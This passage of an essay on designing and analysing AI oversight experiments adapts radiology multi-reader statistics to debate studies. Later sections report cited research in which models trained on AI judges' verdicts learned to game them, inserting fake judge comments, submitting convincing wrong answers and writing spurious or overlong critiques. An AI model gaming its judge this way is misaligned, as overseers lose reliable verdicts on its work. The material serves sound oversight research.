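variance of the difference = 2 × (arm-by-reader variance / R + arm-by-case variance / C + transcript variance / T + remaining variance / N)

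If every judgment has its own transcript, T equals N and nothing changes. If readers share transcripts, the new term shrinks more slowly.

| Transcripts per case in each arm | Judgments per arm | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 500 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 500 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.6 |

If all readers see the same debate about a case, 1,000 judgments could give a less precise estimate than 500 judgments of separate debates. Generating a new transcript with AI debaters costs little compared with a reader's time, so experimenters should usually generate one for each judgment.

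The formula counts the transcript term twice because it assumes that both arms have transcripts. If one arm is unassisted, the term counts only once. If the arm-by-case estimate comes from a pilot with one transcript per case, it already includes the transcript variance, and adding that variance again would make the study larger than necessary.

### Other ways to analyze the judgments

The logistic model is a good first choice when a study has at least a dozen or so readers, several dozen cases and a right-or-wrong outcome. Four alternatives suit other situations.

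**Obuchowski-Rockette.** The analyst replaces each reader's AUC with the reader's accuracy in each arm. The method works with almost any summary of a reader's performance, including weighted errors and the figure of merit for bug-finding, and its degrees of freedom are reliable with as few as four or five readers. Each reader must judge enough cases to produce a meaningful score. The standard version fits poorly with the default design because it assumes that the errors in one reader's two scores are at least as closely related as the errors in two readers' scores from different arms. In the default design, a reader's two scores come from separate cases, while scores from different readers and arms often come from the same cases. The method works best when each reader judges the same cases in both arms, whether all readers share one set of cases or separate groups of readers each have their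 own.

**Gallas's method.** Brandon Gallas estimates the variance from averages over pairs of judgments, using what statisticians call U-statistics. For accuracy, the idea is to count how often both judgments in a pair are right. With the example's variances and 75% accuracy in both arms, the expected shares are:

| What the two judgments have in common | Both right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.25% |
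| Reader | 56.50% |
| Reader and arm | 56.70% |
| Case | 57.55% |
| Case and arm | 59.55% |

Two readers who judge the same case are both right more often if they work in the same arm. The difference, 59.55% minus 57.55%, is the arm-by-case variance, 0.02. The same subtraction for pairs of different cases judged by one reader gives the arm-by-reader variance, 0.002. This approach needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, never fails to converge and works when readers have judged different subsets of the cases. Its estimates are unbiased, but with small samples they are noisy and can be negative.

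In a **two-way cluster bootstrap**, the analyst resamples the readers and the cases separately, with replacement, recalculates the difference between the arms, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results serves as the standard error. The method is easy to program and works for any measure, but it overstates the standard error when residual noise is large, because resampling readers and resampling cases both reproduce that noise. In the starting design, the standard error would be about 50% too large.

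A simpler calculation avoids most of this problem. The analyst computes the variance of the difference three times: with each reader's judgments as one cluster, with each case's judgments as one cluster, and with all judgments independent. The analyst then adds the first two results and subtracts the third, because the sum counts some noise twice. The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz test makes the same kind of correction. For the starting design, the result is 0.00093 + 0.00102 - 0.00075 = 0.0012, which matches the formula.

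It is not enough to account for clustering only among people or only among topics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* grouped people who had deliberated in the same room for one analysis and resampled whole topics for another. Both steps were appropriate, but neither analysis accounts for rooms and topics together.

**Bayesian hierarchical models** have the same terms as the logistic model, plus a prior distribution for each variance, describing which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. The prior keeps the estimates away from impossible or extreme values, so a model with many terms will usually run even on a small data set. But with five readers, the prior may largely determine the estimated arm-by-reader variance. Researchers should explain their choice of prior and show the result under at least one other.

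### Few readers, or one judgment per person

Suppose five readers judge 200 cases between them, again with 500 judgments per arm. The formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points, which suggests a detectable difference of 11.2 points. But five readers provide only four degrees of freedom for estimating variation among readers. If all the uncertainty came from the readers, the detectable difference would be about 15 points. The true figure lies between the two. Many logistic regression programs would use the normal critical value of 1.96 regardless of the number of readers.

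If a study has fewer than four readers, the analyst should treat them as fixed, as advised in radiology, and also report each reader's result separately.

When each person makes one judgment, the model needs random terms only for cases and the case-by-arm interaction. A simple version of the analysis is a t test on each case's assisted accuracy minus its unassisted accuracy. With 1,000 people, 100 cases and the example's variances, the detectable difference is 8.9 points, somewhat smaller than the 9.7 points when 20 people make the same total number of judgments.

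If there are about as many cases as people, most cases will not appear in both arms, so there is little to subtract. Comparing the two arms directly is then enough, unless the cases belong to a few larger topics.

### When the model will not converge

Logistic models with several random terms often fail to converge, or they estimate one of the variances as exactly zero. This is unsurprising when a variance is smaller than its standard error. A zero estimate means the data are too weak to measure the variation, not that all readers benefit equally.

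Analysts usually respond by deleting terms until the program stops reporting problems. The harm depends on which term they delete. The table shows roughly how often, in the starting design, a test at the 5% level would find a difference between equally good arms.

| Random terms in the model | False positives |
|---|---|
| Reader, case, arm-by-reader and arm-by-case | 5% |
| Reader, case and arm-by-case | 7% |
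| Reader, case and arm-by-reader | 10% |
| Reader and case | 15% |
| None | 12% |

A model with random terms for only readers and cases does worse here than one with no random terms, even though it looks more careful. Its two terms remove reader skill and case difficulty from the noise, which is right because they cancel. The interactions do not cancel, but the model treats them as independent from one judgment to the next. Without random terms, skill and difficulty inflate the noise, which partly makes up for the missing interactions.

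The analyst should therefore try other remedies first. Coding the arms as -½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 often helps, as does a different fitting algorithm. Next, the analyst can remove the correlation between readers' general skill and their benefit from assistance, and the corresponding correlation for cases. If the model still fails, the three-part cluster calculation or a Bayesian version is better than a logistic model without the arm-by-case term.

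A linear version of the full model is another option for designs with unequal numbers of judgments. Wen and Gallas estimate its variances from how much unexplained variation each term removes. They warn against using Type III sums of squares because the resulting variance estimates can be unreliable. This common software option removes a main effect while leaving its interactions in the model.

### The case for simpler models

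There is also a good argument for starting with the simpler calculation. In a balanced design, the estimated benefit is the difference between two percentages whichever model the analyst uses, and only the standard error changes. The analyst can compute the three cluster variances in a spreadsheet and see whether readers or cases contribute more uncertainty. A full logistic model requires choices about algorithms, priors and which terms to delete, and researchers could make each choice to get the lowest p-value.

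A full model can also reduce power. If the benefit of assistance hardly varies among readers, estimating that variation from a handful of people adds uncertainty for little gain. This is a reason to omit a term when earlier studies suggest it is small. A non-significant result in the same data is a much weaker reason to omit it, because small studies rarely have the power to detect such variation.

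The logistic model is worth its complexity when the design is unbalanced, when the analyst needs to adjust for something like a reader's first answer, or when the goal is to measure the variation itself. For example, an organization that wants to know which cases are dangerous to review with AI help needs an estimate of the arm-by-case variance, not just a standard error that allows for it.

### What to preregister and report

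Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. The most important item in the plan for an oversight experiment is whether the conclusion should cover new readers, new cases or both. The plan should also name one main comparison and one main measure, and give the smallest difference worth detecting and the variances used to calculate the sample size. It should specify how the analysts will score abstentions and unfinished judgments, which readers they will exclude, and what they will do if the model doesn't converge.

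The plan should specify the AI assistant in the same detail, fixing the model version, the instructions, the number of transcripts per case and any selection among drafts, since changing any of these creates a different arm. Experimenters who expect to improve the assistant along the way should do so in a pilot and freeze it before the test.

Afterwards, the paper should report the difference in percentage points with a 95% interval, the accuracy in each arm, and the estimated variance for every random term. Hillis and Schartz complain that radiologists rarely publish these variance estimates, so the next team has to guess them. Michael and colleagues published the variances for their judges, but planners also need the variances for cases.

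The raw judgments are more valuable than any summary, because other researchers can then fit whichever model they prefer. Each judgment needs its own row:

| Reader | Case | Arm | Transcript | First answer | Final answer | Correct answer | Confidence | Seconds | Position in reader's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R07 | C031 | Debate | T212 | A | B | B | 80 | 540 | 14 |
| R07 | C058 | Unassisted | none | B | B | A | 65 | 310 | 15 |

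Codes can replace readers' names to protect their identities, as long as each reader keeps the same code throughout. If cases are grouped by story, topic or file, the table needs a column for the group. If sessions involve a consultant, it also needs a column for the consultant's assigned side. The transcript code is the easiest to forget, but without it nobody can tell whether five readers made the same mistake because the question was hard or because they all read the same bad debate.

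## Where the radiology methods fail to transfer

Multi-reader, multi-case analysis depends on four assumptions: the reference answers are right, future cases will resemble the sampled ones, the assistant will stay the same, and the readers are separate people. Radiology studies come reasonably close to meeting them. Oversight experiments can violate all four, and adding readers and cases does not fix any of these violations.

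### Wrong reference answers

Radiologists can often check a reading against surgery, a biopsy or what later happens to the patient, but oversight experiments usually rely on an answer key or other people's judgment. In the fact-checking and court studies, the reference answer was the majority view of three reviewers.

Suppose the reference answer is wrong on a share e of two-option questions. On those questions, every correct judgment counts as an error and every error counts as correct, so a true gain registers as a loss of the same size:

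true gain = (1 - e) × gain where the reference is right + e × gain where it is wrong

measured gain = (1 - e) × gain where the reference is right - e × gain where it is wrong

The measured gain is therefore off by 2e times the gain on the questions with wrong reference answers. In the table, e is 10% and unaided readers are right 70% of the time.

| | Gain where reference is right | Gain where reference is wrong | True gain | Measured gain |
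|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance helps equally everywhere | +10 | +10 | +10 | +8 |
| Assistant shares the reference's errors | 0 | -50 | -5 | +5 |
| Assistant is right where the reference is wrong | +5 | +25 | +7 | +2 |

Errors in the answer key that are unrelated to the assistant's errors only shrink the measured gain. But if the assistant and the key share the same mistakes, they can make a real loss of five points look like a gain of five. That could happen if an AI model helped write the key, or if the experts and the model learned the same misconception from the same sources. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

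Answer keys are wrong often enough to matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report that their debate transcripts revealed mismatches between the task descriptions and the tests in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They dropped BigCodeBench and two other datasets because of poor answer quality, according to their post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). Scoring errors can also be unevenly distributed. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, rechecked 300 math answers that a program had marked wrong and an AI judge had accepted. The program had misread 17 of them, and 12 of those came from a single pairing of model and judge.

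An answer key can also be right about a solution's final answer without showing whether the reasoning is sound. In the first version of their post, Elasky and colleagues describe models that reached correct answers to new olympiad problems through nonsensical steps. If a critic correctly points out such a step and the judge rejects the solution because of it, the judge is marked wrong.

Letting an AI model decide what is correct doesn't solve the problem. *RAudit* (2026) had two AI judges score the same answers to 1,000 questions about cause and effect. Three of the five models that had written the answers changed category depending on the judge. The verdict on whether criticism had improved their answers also depended on the judge.

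The best partial remedy is an audit in which experts recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the AI output or the readers' judgments. The sample has to include cases where readers agreed with the answer key. In the second row of the table, 80% of assisted judgments on the affected questions match the key's wrong answer, so an audit of disagreements alone would miss most of the problem.

An audit needs someone who can judge the answers more reliably than the overseer, but oversight matters most on tasks where no such person exists. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using tasks that experts can check, but confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in generalizing from those tasks to ones that nobody can check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) chose math problems so that they could measure accuracy. They say the most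 critical open question is whether their results carry over to subjects without verifiable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### Cases that adapt to the judge

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the model produces more of whatever the judge accepts, including convincing wrong answers. A radiologist's missed diagnoses have no such effect on the shape of later tumors.

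Suppose a judge accepts 5% of a model's wrong answers. An experimenter who samples 1,000 wrong answers gets a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%. Now suppose the model faces a task it cannot solve, makes several attempts and submits the one the judge likes best. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that the judge accepts a wrong answer rises quickly:

| Attempts | Wrong answer accepted |
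|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The judge's ability is the same whether the model makes one attempt or 50. The interval still holds for answers picked at random, but the model no longer submits those. Treating cases as a random factor accounts for a different draw from the same population, but selection and training change the population. Sampling 10,000 answers would give the experimenter a more precise estimate of the 5% but no warning of the 92%.

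Wang observed the change while training small language models on grade-school math problems. A model received a reward when an AI judge accepted its answer, and the judge was not given the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start of training. The table shows the results for the smallest model with two judges from the same family.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy on new problems |
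|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

The larger judge accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the small model's accuracy stayed at about 32%, so training itself doesn't explain the drop to 9%. A study of the 7-billion-parameter judge before training would have found it fairly reliable, but its error rate would then have tripled.

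Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether debate prevents this. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text made to look like a comment from the judge or a critic.

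In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts kept roughly their earlier accuracy for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate, and then stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers.

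This is good evidence that debate can help under pressure, but the result depended on a 150-word limit for each critique. Without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and soon won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A helper that improves judgments before training can therefore become a second source of deception during training.

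People can be swayed too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. Slanted presentation moved verdicts toward the slanted side by 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The debates covered only four stories. Nobody has yet trained a model against human judges in a debate experiment of this kind, so we don't know how far such training would sway people.

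Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. As *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* explains, they also distinguish average-case robustness, where judges do well on typical claims, from worst-case robustness, where judges do well on any claim a debater could choose to make. Experiments that assign debaters a position on a fixed list of questions measure only average-case robustness.

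### Testing at several levels of optimization

An experimenter can treat the amount of optimization as another fixed factor. Each arm would include outputs chosen from, say, 1, 4, 16 and 64 attempts, or outputs from several stages of training, and the results would form a curve for each arm. If the benefit of assistance shrinks as optimization increases, the average over all levels is of little use, because developers will optimize more than any experiment does.

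Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this with AI judges in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination, so the researchers could calculate the result if either side submitted its best of any smaller number of attempts.

On programming problems, choosing solutions only by the judge's approval made them win more often but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Having the critic also submit its best attempt made no detectable difference, but the experiment had only 28 questions in three subjects and could easily have missed a modest effect.

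Picking the best of several attempts takes less compute than training but cannot fully replace it. It finds only tricks the model already uses occasionally, while training can build up a rare trick over many steps and spread it to other questions. A curve that stays flat up to 64 attempts could still change with the next one, and it is even weaker evidence of what a month of training would do.

Paying people to read 50 versions of every argument is too expensive, so an AI model has to choose the version they see, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. This selects arguments that exploit the model's weaknesses, which may differ from people's, so the test could make readers look more robust than they are.

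A second AI judge not used in training is also an imperfect check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned to write outputs that misled one AI judge. These outputs also scored well on a popular benchmark that uses other AI judges.

### Assistants that are soon replaced

Each of the six main oversight experiments drew most of its AI output from a single model, such as GPT-4-Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all of those models now have successors. A hospital buying a radiology program can at least ask for a study of the version it will use.

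The AI assistant is usually a fixed factor, so the conclusion covers only the models in the experiment. Generalizing to future models would require treating the model as a random factor, like the readers, but new models are not random draws from the population that produced earlier ones. Developers build them to be better, often by training them on similar data and on outputs from their predecessors. Running the same model many times does not extend the conclusion to other models, because the runs capture only the variation among that model's transcripts.

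There are also too few models to estimate how much they vary. Suppose three models raise accuracy by exactly 4, 8 and 12 points. If they were a random sample of models, the average gain of 8 points would have a 95% interval from -2 to 18, because three models leave only two degrees of freedom. Eight models with the same spread would narrow it to between 5 and 11. Either interval could mislead if newer models help less. If the oldest of the three produced the gain of 12 and the newest the gain of 4, the next model might add nothing.

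Testing several assistants is still worthwhile because it shows whether the benefit depends on the model and whether it rises or falls as models improve, but it makes the estimates less precise. In the design with 20 readers, 100 cases and 500 judgments per arm, the smallest detectable gain was 9.7 points. If the 500 assisted judgments are split among three assistants, the smallest detectable gain over unaided work rises to about 12 points for each assistant, and the smallest detectable difference between two assistants is about 14 points. Testing two models that are far apart in ability is usually more informative than testing three similar ones.

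Experimenters can also report results separately for cases where the assistant was right and where it was wrong. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, full assistance produced a gain of about 15 points where the AI was right and a loss of about 16 where it was wrong. If readers responded the same way to a model that was right on 90% of such sentences, the average gain would be 0.9 × 15 - 0.1 × 16, or about 12 points, instead of the study's 2.5.

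That projection is a reasonable first guess, but a better model's remaining mistakes will probably be harder to spot, so readers may lose more than 16 points on them. Finding out requires a retest, with new readers or new cases and a new unassisted arm so that practice doesn't distort the comparison. An organization could keep a set of unpublished cases ready for this, though developers may have replaced the model again by the time the results arrive.

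### AI models as judges

AI judges allow experiments so large that they would be unaffordable with people. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls for their 2024 experiments, which covered 128 questions in each of nine tasks and used models that are now far behind the best. They found that debate had a mixed record against unassisted judges. They suggested that this was because AI judges had little practice at weighing debates, and called for comparisons with human judges.

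Elasky and colleagues used newer models and a slightly different kind of debate. A stronger model solved a problem, and a critic (another copy of that model) said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. In the consultancy arm, the stronger model defended its own solution without a critic. The table shows how much more accurate the judges were with debate, as reported in the updated *When does debate help a weak judge?*.

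| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 10.8 | 5.0 to 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 10.9 | 4.2 to 17.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.6 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Math | 2.5 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.3 | -0.4 to 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Math | 5.0 | 1.8 to 8.1 |
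| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.6 | -2.2 to 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Math | 1.5 | -0.5 to 3.4 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. On code problems, the gpt-oss judge often failed to check. Without a critic, 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts involved real checking, compared with only 16% to 31% with one. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge dismissed the objection by citing a safeguard the program did not contain.

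This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only five pairs of models. Debate's gain over consultancy is also partly due to consultancy making judgments worse. On math, the gpt-oss judge did about as well with only the solution as with a full debate, but it did worse when it also saw the consultant's defense.

The intervals come from resampling the questions, so they cover new questions of the same kind with the same models, but not other judges. The eight rows contain only five pairs of models, and three of those pairs appear twice.

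The AI experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* show how much the results depend on the judge. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from eight models on the same 100 subtopics that their human judges saw. The table gives six of the models' accuracy before and after a debate when they were given no instructions about what to believe.

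| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

A team that used only GPT-5.2 would have concluded that debate helps, and one that used only Gemma would have concluded that it does serious harm.

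### Why repeated runs are not more readers

Running one AI judge repeatedly measures how consistent that judge is, not how judges differ, just as it would if one radiologist read the same scan 100 times. Carro and colleagues ran the commercial models at a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so repeating a question word for word would have added almost no information.

The variance formula for sizing an experiment contains the term 2 × arm-by-reader variance / R, where R is the number of readers. With one AI judge, R is 1 however many times it is run. If AI judges differed in how much they gain as much as the people in the sizing example did (a variance of 0.002), any conclusion about AI judges in general would have a standard error of at least 6.3 points. Data from one judge could not show this, because estimating the variation among judges requires more than one.

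Several models used as judges provide less information than the same number of independent judges, because models learn from overlapping data, and versions from one developer may share much of their training. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, three judges provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, seven provide as much as 1.75, and no number of judges could provide more than two.

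Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of judges are consistent with this. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy under any method. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven that mixed different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference.

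Judges of similar size from different developers can also differ widely. Wang trained the same small model against each of three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The rates at which the judges accepted wrong answers rose by 37%, 67% and 85% of the maximum possible increase. Wang also tested 12 pairings of model and judge, and warns that intervals calculated across them are too narrow because the same models and judges appear in several pairings.

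Researchers can avoid most of these problems by treating each AI judge as fixed and the cases as random, provided they report every judge separately. This analysis is right when the judge tested is the one that will be used, as in training that relies on a particular model's verdicts. If the developer changes the judge, the result no longer applies.

### From AI judges to people

AI judges are poor substitutes for human judges. In the hidden-story experiments, Khan and colleagues found that human judges outperformed AI judges in every arm. On the ten science and technology topics, people improved with debate while most AI judges did not, even though both judged debates from the same set.

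One likely reason is that people and AI judges started with different knowledge. Before the debates, people were right about 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing, while AI judges without assigned beliefs were right about 80% of the time. A debate could give people facts they lacked. The AI judges had probably learned many of those facts in training, so a debate could do little more than confirm their answers or persuade them to switch.

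A model told to hold a false belief is not the same as a person who holds one. When Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 false general beliefs, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. They acknowledge that they told the model both to stay in character and to change its mind for good reasons, so the result may partly reflect how it handled conflicting instructions.

AI judges are still useful for finding faults in a procedure, such as an unclear prompt or a critic that always wins, before people spend hours on it. An experimenter can also have people and AI judges assess the same sample and check whether assistance helps both on the same cases. If it does, AI judges can help choose among similar versions of a method. But their results should not determine whether the method is tested with people, because a team that had screened debate with Claude Sonnet 4 would have dropped it before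 finding out that it helped people.
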